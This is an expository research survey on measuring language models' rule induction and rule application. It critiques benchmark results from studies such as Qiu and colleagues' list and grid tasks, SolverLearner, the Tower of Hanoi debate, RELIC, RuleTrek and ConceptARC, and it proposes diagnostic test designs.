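| Problems | Program applies the rules (raw / task) | GPT-4 applies the rules (raw / task) |
|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 82.5% / 59.0% | 77.8% / 47.0% |
| MiniSCAN | 93.3% / 85.0% | 67.6% / 0.0% |
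| List Functions | 71.2% / 61.2% | 65.8% / 50.0% |
| MiniARC | 18.7% / 14.6% | 10.8% / 5.4% |

The drop on MiniSCAN is the study's best-known result. Part of the drop is again due to the measure, since a 67.6% chance on each of ten inputs leaves only a 2% chance of getting them all right. But raw accuracy also fell by 26 points, on rules GPT-4 had produced itself. MiniSCAN rules are hard to apply because the solver has to use them in order of priority and feed the result of one rule into another. GPT-4 normally had to write the output straight away, but asking it to think step by step did not help, and neither did a majority vote over five answers. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 also did worse than the program on all four sets.

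The gap probably understates how often GPT-4 misapplied its rules. When a rule is wrong, applying it correctly gives a wrong answer, and misapplying it may give the right one by chance. These chance successes offset some of the cases where misapplying a rule led to a wrong answer. A tester can avoid this by comparing the model's output with the program's output for the same rule, instead of comparing both with the reference answer.

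Newer models still make mistakes as interpreters when a rule requires many steps. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gives models rules in the logic language Prolog and asks them to answer queries using those rules. GPT-5.5 was the best of eight reasoning models, but its accuracy fell to 67% on queries that needed a chain of 20 steps. Most of the models did no better than chance on queries that needed more than ten steps.

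Another way to find the weaker stage is to let one model write the rules and another apply them. Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, did this on List Functions, with no program involved:

| Who wrote the rules | Who applied them | Raw accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 46.6% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 58.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 76.1% | 56.2% |

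Zhu and colleagues conclude that induction is harder than application, because GPT-3.5's task accuracy was 15.2% without any rules and more than doubled with GPT-4's rules. Their own figures give reason to doubt this. Replacing GPT-3.5's rules with GPT-4's raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 to apply the rules raised it by 21.8. Some of the second gain may come from GPT-4 choosing better among stored rules, but application clearly mattered a great deal.

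### Noisy and unfamiliar demonstrations

Qiu and colleagues altered one or two numbers in the outputs of some list demonstrations to test how robust the induced rules were. With the full refinement procedure, GPT-4 did substantially worse even when only one of the eight demonstrations was wrong. Telling it that some might be wrong helped but did not fully restore its performance.

The procedure may account for part of this result. A correct rule fails on a corrupted demonstration, so the model is told that its rule does not work and is asked for another. The selection step likewise favours a rule with an exception for the corrupted case. GPT-4 lost much less accuracy without selection or feedback. On a single attempt, its task accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.8% with one corrupted demonstration, although it fell to 12.4% with four.

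People also struggled with the corrupted lists. On a sample of 50 problems, judges compared GPT-4's rules with rules that people had written, and rated how well each matched the demonstrations. The measure was how often each rule was rated at least as good as the other. Without a warning about errors, corrupting the demonstrations reduced this share by 58% for GPT-4 and 39% for people. With a warning, it fell by 31% for GPT-4 and 34% for people. On this measure, GPT-4 was more fragile than people only when there was no warning.

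The test with unfamiliar demonstrations replaced MiniSCAN's English colour names with invented words, so that an input might translate to "zup" instead of RED. The underlying rules did not change. Task accuracy on a single attempt fell from 46% to 38% for GPT-4, from 8% to 3% for GPT-3.5 and from 13% to 9% for Claude 2. These drops are modest on 100 problems, but all three models did worse, and a solver that relied only on the structure of the demonstrations would have scored the same on both versions.

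### When the translator can see the demonstrations

For List Functions and MiniARC, GPT-4 wrote its rules in ordinary words, and Qiu and colleagues had a language model translate each rule into Python code before running it. The translator could correct a badly worded rule or introduce a mistake into a good one. They inspected some of the translations and found that most were faithful. They also had GPT-4 write its rules directly in Python. Task accuracy with these rules was 65.6% on List Functions and 13.8% on MiniARC, compared with 61.2% and 14.6% for the rules translated from words. Translation therefore had little net effect on accuracy, at least when the translator received the rule but not the demonstrations.

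In another well-known procedure, called hypothesis search, the translator does receive the demonstrations. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each stage of this procedure failed, using GPT-4o on 100 list problems. A generator writes 64 rules in words, and a summarizer condenses them to eight. An implementor then writes eight Python programs for each rule and revises those that fail on the demonstrations, up to three times. Each problem had 11 trials, each with one test input. The first trial had no demonstrations, and each later trial added one.

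A language model compared the written rules with a description of the true rule. The generator produced at least one correct rule in 46.4% of trials, and a correct rule remained after the summarizer step in only 34.5%. Yet the implementor found a program that reproduced all the demonstrations in 61.2%. The table shows how this happened. Its counts add up to 5,509, slightly more than the study's 5,500 trials.

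| Rules in words | Trials | A program reproduced all demonstrations | It also gave the right test output | Right test output in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after both stages | 1,896 | 1,840 | 1,804 | 1,818 |
| Correct rule lost by the summarizer | 665 | 498 | 449 | 501 |
| No correct rule from the generator | 2,948 | 1,039 | 299 | 1,092 |

In the bottom row, the procedure got the test input right in 1,092 trials although none of its 64 rules was correct. Parab and colleagues describe these as rescues by the implementor. But in 793 of them, no program had reproduced all the demonstrations, so the right output came from a program that had failed on at least one demonstration or, on a first trial, had none to fit. When a program fit all the demonstrations but the rule in words was wrong, the program got the test input right only 29% of the time, compared with 98% when the rule was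 correct.

The middle row shows why a tester cannot assume that the program succeeded because of the rule. In these trials the summarizer had lost the correct rule, but the program still got the test input right three quarters of the time. The implementor's prompt contains the demonstrations and offers the rule only as guidance that it "may want to use", so the implementor can ignore the rule and work out the answer from the demonstrations. Some of these cases may instead be mistakes by the language model that judged the summaries. Either way, the program's score measures two attempts at induction, one in words and one in code.

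Using a single test input makes the problem worse, because a wrong rule can pass by chance. Parab and colleagues found that 45.4% of the programs that passed did not match the true rule, though this figure also depends on the language model's judgement. A wrong rule that gives the right output on half of all inputs has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one test, but only a 1 in 256 chance of passing eight independent tests.

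Hypothesis search reached an average test accuracy of 48.7%, close to the 52.1% that people reached on the same problems. GPT-4o scored 35.9% when it wrote a program directly from the demonstrations. The improvement may not come from stating rules in words, because hypothesis search could call the model up to 257 times per trial, while the direct method called it once.

### Rules written in code, grammar and logic

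The language the model writes its rule in also affects the score. Python can express almost any rule for lists, and models are trained on a great deal of it. A narrower notation makes the interpreter simpler, but a model can infer the pattern and still fail to write it correctly in that notation. For ACRE, GPT-4 only had to label each object as switching on the light, not switching it on, or undetermined. MiniSCAN required grammar rules in a special format, each with a priority number. Meta's LLaMA2-70B scored zero there with the rule procedure, although it had answered 6.8% of the inputs correctly without it. Qiu and colleagues note that some models' rules were badly formed, so this zero could reflect trouble with the notation as well as with induction.

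Some patterns are hard to put into any notation. Qiu and colleagues left out 19 MiniARC grid problems because their rules depended on matching particular shapes and were difficult to describe. For the remaining problems, people wrote instructions such as "drop the object" or compared the movement to Tetris, while GPT-4 tended to write long conditions about the values of neighbouring cells. A person can easily follow an instruction like "drop the object", but a programmer would have to decide what counts as an object and when it stops falling.

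A good checker for rules in logic separates errors of form from errors of content. The checker that Helff and colleagues built for their train problems reports whether the rule is valid Prolog, whether it classifies every train correctly, and what share of the trains it classifies correctly. The share can make a useless rule look better than it is, since "every train is eastbound" gets 50% if half the trains are eastbound. Without the validity check, a tester may mistake a formatting problem for a failure of induction. On Batzoglou's full-observation problems, for example, Grok 4 returned a readable formula only 89.3% of the time. Its score of 50.7% counts the rest as failures, but when it did return a readable formula, it was right about 57% of the time.

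Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs*, sorted the errors in models' Prolog programs into errors of logic and errors of syntax. All of GPT-4o's errors were in the logic, whereas 46% of those made by Llama3-8B, a much smaller model, were in the syntax. Gemma-7B never produced a valid program, so its results don't show whether it could find the rules. The best models came close to Popper, a search program built for such problems, but fell behind it on long chains of relations, even though these were among the simplest rules in structure.

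Their procedure also deleted all recursive rules, meaning those that refer to themselves, before scoring. Even correct ones were removed, although four of the seven categories of problem involved recursion. In the same study, GPT-4o's score on one category fell from 0.75 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, as noise increased. But the experimenters removed more of the relevant data at the same time, so wrong facts may not be the main cause of the drop.

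In 2026, Benterki and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 logic problems. The models still solved all 30 when the relations' meaningful names were removed, but they needed between half a round and one round more on average. A problem counted as solved if the rule fitted the given examples, with no test on new ones. In one problem about how pointers work in computer programs, GPT-5.4 Pro found a correct rule but produced a wrong one when asked to simplify it. The wrong rule still passed because the problem contained no negative examples.

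The models also used parts of Prolog that the problems had not listed as available. In one case, a model used the symbol for "not equal" to reach a short solution in four rounds, while Popper, which could not use it, needed 26. Such additions are useful in practice, but they enlarge the set of permitted rules, so the examples may no longer identify a single rule.

On harder logic problems, the surrounding software can do more of the solving in place of the model. The table compares two methods on 64 difficult problems from Batzoglou's benchmark, each allowed up to six rounds. One is the search program of *Hypothesis Frontier*, which repairs a model's faulty formulas, and the other is asking the model again from the original prompt. "Fits" is the share of problems for which the final formula was right about every given object, and "holds" is the share for which it was also right in every new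 world.

| Model | First formula fits | Asked again: fits / holds | With repair: fits / holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.8% | 78.1% / 29.7% | 89.1% / 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37.5% | 56.2% / 28.1% | 81.2% / 32.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.2% | 37.5% / 25.0% | 51.6% / 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 7.8% | 18.8% / 15.6% | 34.4% / 18.8% |

Repair and feedback produced many more formulas that fit, but added few that held in new worlds. For Grok 4.5, the number of problems with a formula that held in new worlds fell from 16 to 12.

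### Rule application inside the search

Even when a program applies the final rule, a model may have to apply other rules to find it. For example, a model considering "keep the smallest element" needs to try that rule on the demonstrations before it can reject it. If it misapplies a rule at this stage, it may keep a wrong rule or reject the right one, and the tester will record the application error as a failure of induction.

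The results of Qiu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. In one condition, GPT-4 checked its own candidate rules against the demonstrations. In another, a program checked the candidates before the rules were given back to GPT-4. Both conditions allowed up to three rounds of five candidates, and GPT-4 always applied the final rule.

| Problems | Program checked the candidates (raw / task) | GPT-4 checked the candidates (raw / task) |
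|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 77.8% / 47.0% | 70.0% / 32.0% |
| MiniSCAN | 67.6% / 0.0% | 46.3% / 0.0% |
| List Functions | 65.8% / 50.0% | 67.4% / 52.0% |
| MiniARC | 10.8% / 5.4% | 15.1% / 9.2% |

When GPT-4 did its own checking, it did considerably worse on ACRE and MiniSCAN but slightly better on the other two datasets. Its weakness at applying rules therefore seems to have made them harder to find in some kinds of problem but not in others.

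Feedback from a program removes much of this burden, which is one reason refined scores are so high. With one candidate per round, GPT-4's task accuracy on MiniSCAN rose from 46% after one round to 95% after up to three, with GPT-4 writing all the rules and the program finding the mistakes in them. The 46% is closer to what GPT-4 could induce unaided, although it still includes any mistakes GPT-4 made while weighing up rules before writing one down. Reasoning models can try many rules in their long chains of steps, so even their first stated rule may depend heavily on applying rules.

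A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. If a rule gives the right output for many well-chosen inputs, and the interpreter relied only on the rule, then the rule is good, however the model arrived at it. If the rule fails, the model may never have generated the right one, may have rejected it after a faulty check, or may have been unable to write it in the required notation.

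## Testing application alone by giving the model the rule

To measure application, a tester gives the model the true rule and a test input, withholds the demonstrations, and scores the output. A model told to add 36 and 33 in base 8 should write 71, because 6+3 is nine, which is 11 in base 8, and 3+3 plus the carried 1 is 7. A model that uses decimal addition instead writes 69, which is invalid because base 8 has no digit 9. Such an error is not a failure of induction, since the model was given the rule. The model may have misread the rule, made a mistake while applying it, or stopped before finishing the answer.

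### Replacing each stage in turn

To isolate each stage, Cheng and colleagues ran this test on the same rules as SolverLearner, their test of induction. Here they supplied the rule and the model only had to apply it, whereas in SolverLearner the model induced the rule and Python applied it. Any errors must therefore come from the stage the model performed. In two further conditions, the model had to answer directly from eight examples, either with the rule or without it.

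They used 20 rules from four families:

- **Addition:** two-digit sums in base 8, 9, 10, 11 or 16.
- **Word order:** three-word sentences in one of five unusual orders, such as "shirts sue hates", in which the model has to identify the subject, verb and object.
- **Compass directions:** rooms with three objects, whose coordinates the model has to give under the ordinary compass or one of six altered ones. All three must be right.
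- **Ciphers:** Morse code, the Caesar cipher (which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places) and a cipher that sorts a word's letters alphabetically, so that "school" becomes "chloos".

The models were the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Claude 3 Sonnet from early 2024. The table shows GPT-4's scores on seven of the rules.

| Rule | Rule only | Rule and examples | Examples only | Examples, Python applies the model's rule |
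|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 8 | 60.0% | 57.6% | 25.5% | 100% |
| Addition in base 10 | 99.9% | 86.0% | 54.5% | 100% |
| Object-subject-verb order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary compass | 11.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compass turned by 90° | 2.4% | 64.3% | 56.0% | 100% |
| Sorting cipher | 72.6% | 77.4% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Caesar cipher | 0% | 6.0% | 58.3% | 100% |

GPT-4 induced all 20 rules perfectly, but when given only the rule, it applied just six perfectly, namely the five word orders and Morse code. Cheng and colleagues conclude that application is harder than induction.

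Their clearest evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which GPT-3.5 and a Python interpreter received the same code for addition. The code was correct, so every error was GPT-3.5's. The table compares these scores with those from the main experiment.

| Addition in base | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python runs the supplied code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 follows the same code | 39.8% | 19.6% | 93.4% | 15.2% | 64.0% |
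| GPT-3.5, told the base | 33.0% | 11.7% | 100% | 6.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-3.5 induces the rule, Python applies it | 57.1% | 46.2% | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |
| Claude 3, told the base | 71.0% | 18.5% | 99.6% | 33.4% | 86.8% |
| Claude 3 induces the rule, Python applies it | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 clearly had trouble applying rules. But the last two rows contradict the general conclusion. Claude 3 added correctly in base 8 most of the time when told the base, but it never produced a working program from the examples. It also did worse at induction than at application in bases 9 and 11 and on the sorting cipher.

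### What the SolverLearner scores leave out

Some of the low application scores come from incomplete prompts. The compass prompt placed the model in the middle of a room 500 units wide and gave north as [0, 1] and east as [1, 0]. It did not say where the coordinates start or how far away the objects are. The expected position for an object in the east was (500, 250), measured from a corner, but (250, 0), measured from the middle, would be just as reasonable. The examples showed which coordinates to use, which is probably why adding them raised GPT-4's score on the ordinary compass from 11.9% to 100%. Claude 3 scored at least 98.8% on all seven compasses with both the rule and examples, compared with 1.2% to 60.7% with the rule alone.

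The Caesar cipher results are also suspicious. GPT-4 decoded 58.3% of the words from examples alone, but only 6.0% when it also had the rule. A correct and complete rule should not make the task harder, so the rule's wording probably misled the model. A tester can avoid such problems by stating every convention that affects the output and showing the format with an example from a different rule, so that the model can copy only the format.

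The perfect induction scores rest on less evidence than they seem to. One correct program solves every sum in a given base, so a score of 100% on hundreds of sums may reflect a single success. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 both scored exactly 9.5% in base 11, as they would if they had written the same faulty program. The prompt for sums also revealed part of the solution by specifying that only the base was unknown.

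Cheng and colleagues also left out chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, because they regarded it as a way to improve deduction. This put application at a disadvantage, especially since they did invite the model to write its program "step by step" in the induction prompt for addition. Their results therefore support only the narrower conclusion that, without chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 identified a few familiar kinds of rule more reliably than it applied them.

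### Applying one rule many times

Written reasoning greatly increases the number of steps a model can carry out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues measured this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that needs no induction or planning. The model receives a list that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The tester then names words from the list, and the model keeps a running total of their numbers. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −5, the total after both is 7. Naming more words adds steps without changing the rule.

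Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that its errors are independent and that it never corrects them. It then completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, H is about 69 steps if p is 99% and about 693 steps if p is 99.9%. A two-step test would hardly distinguish these models, since they would score 98% and 99.8%.

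In the experiment, p was not constant. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was nearly perfect on the first word, but when it gave each total without written reasoning, its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 words. Sinha and colleagues suspected that a model's earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely, so they changed the totals in the conversation so that a chosen share were wrong. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Without written reasoning, the largest models were almost perfect at the hundredth step when the earlier totals were correct, but got worse as the share of wrong totals increased. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

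The researchers also named many words at once and found the most that each model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. The two-digit sums in SolverLearner take only a few steps each, so they would be a poor test of application for such a model.

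### Puzzles with the algorithm supplied

Other researchers found much earlier failures in reasoning models that had a complete algorithm. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third as a spare. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks. The supplied algorithm solves the puzzle for n disks in three stages:

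1. Move the n−1 smaller disks to the spare peg, using this same algorithm.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the n−1 smaller disks onto it, again using this algorithm.

The models' accuracy collapsed at roughly the same number of disks with and without the algorithm. Critics objected that the algorithm is famous, so the models may have gained nothing from seeing it. But if the models already knew the algorithm, they still failed to apply it.

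Shojaee and colleagues answered the objection with a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which the solver swaps two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping. Supplying an algorithm again did not help. However, with this algorithm the model still has to search for the solution by trying possible moves one after another and backtracking from dead ends. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can apply a known series of steps.

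Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the Tower of Hanoi failures came from limits on output. Some models had stopped partway through and written that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Lawsen ran few trials, and asking for a program also changes what is tested, because the model only has to produce the algorithm and the computer carries out the 32,767 moves.

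The token counts are also evidence against output limits as the main cause. Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move, so the 255 moves for eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, far below the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed well before the limit and suggests that they ended their answers early. Stopping early could explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50.

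Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether long outputs explain the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new request started from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so long answers were not the only problem. One drawback of this method is that the model has to work out from each new position where it is in the solution. They also did not supply the algorithm, so some of the failures may have been in planning.

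### Applying many rules together

In practice, a model often has to pick out the rules that matter from a long list and combine them. Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC*, published in 2026, test this with invented grammars. A small grammar might contain these rules:

S → X Y, X → P Q, P → t1, Q → t2, Y → t3

The model receives a grammar and a string and has to answer yes or no to whether the string fits the grammar. In one example grammar, starting from S and replacing each symbol by its rule gives "t1 t2 t3", so that string fits, but "t2 t1 t3" does not. The benchmark has 200 grammars, some with hundreds of rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

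The researchers ran eight models in April and May 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 70.4%, where guessing would give 50%. If o3 had worked out some answers correctly and guessed the rest at random, it would have worked out only about 41% of them, since 2 × 0.704 − 1 = 0.408. Every model fell to near chance on the largest grammars, and accuracy also dropped quickly as the strings grew longer.

The standard method for this problem takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the string's length, but the length of the models' reasoning peaked on fairly short strings, at around a tenth of the permitted maximum, and then declined. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of three GPT-4.1 models and found that, as strings grew longer, the models more often guessed from features such as length instead of deriving the string from the rules. The researchers believe o3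 did the same, but they could infer this only from the length of its reasoning because OpenAI does not show the reasoning itself.

Application accuracy, like answer accuracy, can include correct answers that do not come from the rule. In one case, a model correctly rejected a string because the string lacked a certain symbol, but that symbol did not occur anywhere in the grammar. Such lucky answers are common on yes-or-no tests and would be much rarer if the model had to give the full derivation.

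More recent models also struggle to apply rules from real documents. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) gave 11 models 240 tasks based on sources such as tax software, security standards and game rules. The models could search files and run code. In one setting, they had to find the relevant rules in the original documents and solve the task. In another, they received the relevant rules and the links between them, and only had to apply the rules to the facts in the files. The table gives scores out of 100 for the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol.

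| Domain | Rules supplied | Model finds the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Games | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Software policy | 68.0 | 59.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Procurement | 43.1 | 26.9 |
| PostgreSQL (database software) | 25.2 | 25.5 |
| All tasks | 60.4 | 55.3 |

Supplying the rules raised every model's overall score by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, but the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, still fell about 40 points short of full marks. Some of that shortfall comes from correct answers, which are marked on the quality of their reasoning, while wrong answers score zero. GPT-6.1-Sol must therefore have answered more than 60.4% of the tasks correctly when it had the rules. This setting tests more than application, because the models also had to collect facts from several files. Finding the rules when they aren't supplied doesn't test induction, because the documents already state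 them.

In a third setting, the models only had to identify the relevant rules and how they depend on one another. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 62.5, but this setting was marked differently, so the score does not show whether finding rules is easier than applying them.

Yuan and colleagues attribute 54.9% of GPT-6.1-Sol's failures in the full task to choosing the wrong rules, but supplying the rules raised its score by only five points. They classified each failure by its earliest decisive error, so even with the right rules, the model may still make a later error that the earlier one had hidden.

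A model can fail to find a rule or fail to apply one it has found. In a tax task, Qwen3.8-Flash missed the rule that a short-term loss of $5,000 must be subtracted from a long-term gain of $35,000, and calculated a tax of $16,564. When given the rules, it calculated the correct tax of $15,644. In a game task, the same model found the rule that a protective spell ends after saving a character once, but then treated the spell as still active. Supplying that rule would not have helped, since the model had already found it.

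### One misreading, fifty wrong answers

Models failed even more starkly in *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (Klein and Hoffart, 2026). Klein and Hoffart gave GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 the contents of a sales database, along with its structure, program code and tables of rules. The rules include how to calculate an order's total and which status changes are allowed, such as from "pending" to "shipped". The models had to decide whether each of 100 databases obeyed all the rules. Half did, and each of the others broke exactly one.

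GPT-5.5 rejected all 50 legal databases. Its accuracy was 50%, the same as answering "illegal" every time. Neither more reasoning effort nor the ability to run database queries helped. With high effort, it rejected all 50 illegal databases and named the right kind of violation in 41 of them, so it had understood many of the rules. However, it also reported an illegal change of status in every legal database. Klein and Hoffart trace the problem to rules that the model stated wrongly. For example, a new order has "pending" as both its previous and current status, which is allowed, but the model got this convention wrong in its queries.

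The 50 wrong answers should therefore not be counted as 50 independent errors. A database is legal only if it passes every check, so a single check that is too strict can reject all of them. Seven queries that the researchers derived from the same rules classified every database correctly, which suggests the calculations were not the obstacle. The prompt may also have left the convention for new orders unclear, in which case the test would be partly at fault.

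Kimi-K2.6 accepted two of the 50 legal databases. It returned nothing for 14 of the 100 databases, eight of them legal. Excluding those eight, it accepted two of 42, so missing outputs explain little of its failure.

### Finding the cause of an application error

These studies suggest changing one feature of the test at a time to distinguish errors caused by misreading the rule, slips over many steps and limits on output. This could be done with addition in base 8, for example.

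1. **Begin with short inputs that use every part of the rule.** Include sums with and without a carry. If the model always leaves out the carry or always adds in decimal, it has probably misread the rule or fallen back on a habit.
2. **Lengthen the input and keep the rule the same.** A model that gets each column right 98% of the time should solve about 96% of two-digit sums, 82% of ten-digit sums and 36% of fifty-digit sums. A steeper fall means that errors become more frequent as the work continues. To measure this, mark each column using the carry that the model actually brought into it.
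3. **Lengthen the rule text and keep the input the same.** Put the instruction for base 8 into a manual with 10 and then 100 instructions for other tasks. The sum takes the same number of steps, so a lower score points to trouble finding or reading the instruction.
4. **Let the model write a program and run it.** The computer will not slip, but it will faithfully carry out a misread rule.
5. **Change the output limit separately.** Raise the limit or ask for the answer in parts, and count empty and unfinished replies apart from wrong ones. The limit may include the model's written reasoning, so even a short answer can run into it.

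The table shows the pattern to expect if only one cause is at work.

| Cause | Short inputs | Longer inputs | Longer rule text | Program allowed | Higher output limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread rule | Same error whenever that part of the rule matters | Same error continues | Errors may increase | No improvement | No improvement |
| Slips | Few errors | Errors build up | Little change | Large improvement | Little change |
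| Output limit | No errors | Replies break off | Little change | Large improvement | Large improvement |

Asking for a program helps with both slips and output limits, so Lawsen's experiment could not distinguish between them. Asking for the moves in parts comes closer to separating them, if the model also receives the algorithm and a record of its progress. In the database test, GPT-5.5 did not improve with queries and repeated an error, both of which suggest that it misread the rule.

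As in tests of induction, a model may write a faulty program only because it has trouble writing code. The tester should therefore check that the model can write working programs for similar rules that it already applies correctly without code.

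## Judging rules that a model states in words

If a model states a rule that no program can run, such as "remove the top and bottom objects", a person or another language model has to judge it. The judge either compares the rule with the intended one or tries it on a new input.

### Asking for a rule and a grid together

Beger and colleagues relied on human judges. They used ConceptARC, a collection of 480 grid puzzles that Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a test grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 30 puzzles each, and the designers meant them to be easy for people.

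The researchers asked three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) for a rule and an output grid in the same reply. The test had an image version and a text version, in which each colour was a digit from 0 to 9. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from the 2023 study, in which people had solved the puzzles as pictures and written down their rules.

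The team compared each rule with the designers' own and gave it one of three labels. One puzzle, in which the top and bottom objects disappear, produced an example of each:

- **Correct-intended:** the rule captures the idea the designers had in mind. Claude's rule was to remove the highest and lowest coloured regions and keep the rest.
- **Correct-unintended:** the rule fits the demonstrations but uses some other pattern. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. This fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong output for the test grid.
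- **Incorrect:** the rule fails on the demonstrations. o3 removed all the smallest objects, which did not account for every demonstration.

The labels depend on the idea behind a rule, not its wording. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. o3 described it as the middle element of a list and gave a formula for its position, and the team accepted this as the intended rule. Claude's rule chose the second smallest of the values that appeared least often. Its output was also correct, but the team labelled the rule unintended.

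### Gaps in both directions

The table shows results at medium reasoning effort with Python tools available. Beger and colleagues reported the labels separately for correct and incorrect grids, and the table combines them into shares of all 480 puzzles. Rules that were missing or too unclear to label make up the remainder. The last column covers correct grids only.

| Model and input | Correct grids | Intended rules | Unintended rules | Incorrect rules | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
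|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% | 27% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 14.6% | 21.3% | 19% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 21.9% | 30.6% | 28% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 18.5% | 35.6% | 30% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 68.8% | 39% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 5.6% | 68.1% | 21% |

People produced correct grids 73% of the time, and o3 did slightly better when it received text. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

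When the puzzles were given as text, o3 and Claude stated the intended rule almost equally often, on 275 and 276 puzzles. This similarity was also not visible in their answer scores, because o3 produced many more correct grids. Formatting explains a little of the difference, since counting correct grids in unrequested formats would raise Claude's score from 55.0% to 59.2%. Much of the rest arises because 76 of o3's unintended rules gave the correct grid, compared with 25 of Claude's.

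o3's answer score is 75.6%, but it states the intended rule only 57.3% of the time. The answer score therefore overstates its ability at induction if only intended rules count as correct. If every rule that fits the demonstrations counts, o3's rule accuracy is 85.8%, and the answer score understates its ability.

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the correct grid. For o3, the gap was 10.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.2 to 15.5. Failure to apply the rule explains only part of this gap. The researchers found signs of misperception, such as a wrong grid size, a misplaced object or a confused colour, in 49% of o3's image responses, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. A model that misjudges the size of the test grid will give a wrong answer even if it applies the right rule correctly.

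Large outputs were also hard for o3. In the "Count" group, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 solved 53% of the image puzzles and people solved 61%. In the "CleanUp" group, where the solver has to reproduce most of the input grid, o3 solved 23% and people solved 89%.

### Reasoning effort and Python

Beger and colleagues labelled the rules that o3 stated at two levels of reasoning effort, with and without Python. The table again combines their figures into shares of all puzzles.

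| o3 setting | Text: correct grids | Text: intended rules | Text: unintended rules | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules | Images: unintended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 68.3% | 53.5% | 20.6% | 6.7% | 31.7% | 4.6% |
| Medium effort | 77.1% | 54.6% | 28.3% | 5.6% | 30.4% | 5.8% |
| Low effort, Python | 67.9% | 47.9% | 27.7% | 18.1% | 37.7% | 10.0% |
| Medium effort, Python | 75.6% | 57.3% | 28.5% | 29.2% | 40.0% | 18.5% |

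When o3 worked from text without Python, more reasoning effort raised the share of correct grids by almost nine points. The share of intended rules rose by only one point, while the share of unintended rules rose by nearly eight. The extra reasoning seems to have helped o3 find rules that fitted, but rarely the ones the designers intended. With Python available, however, more effort raised the share of intended rules by nine points.

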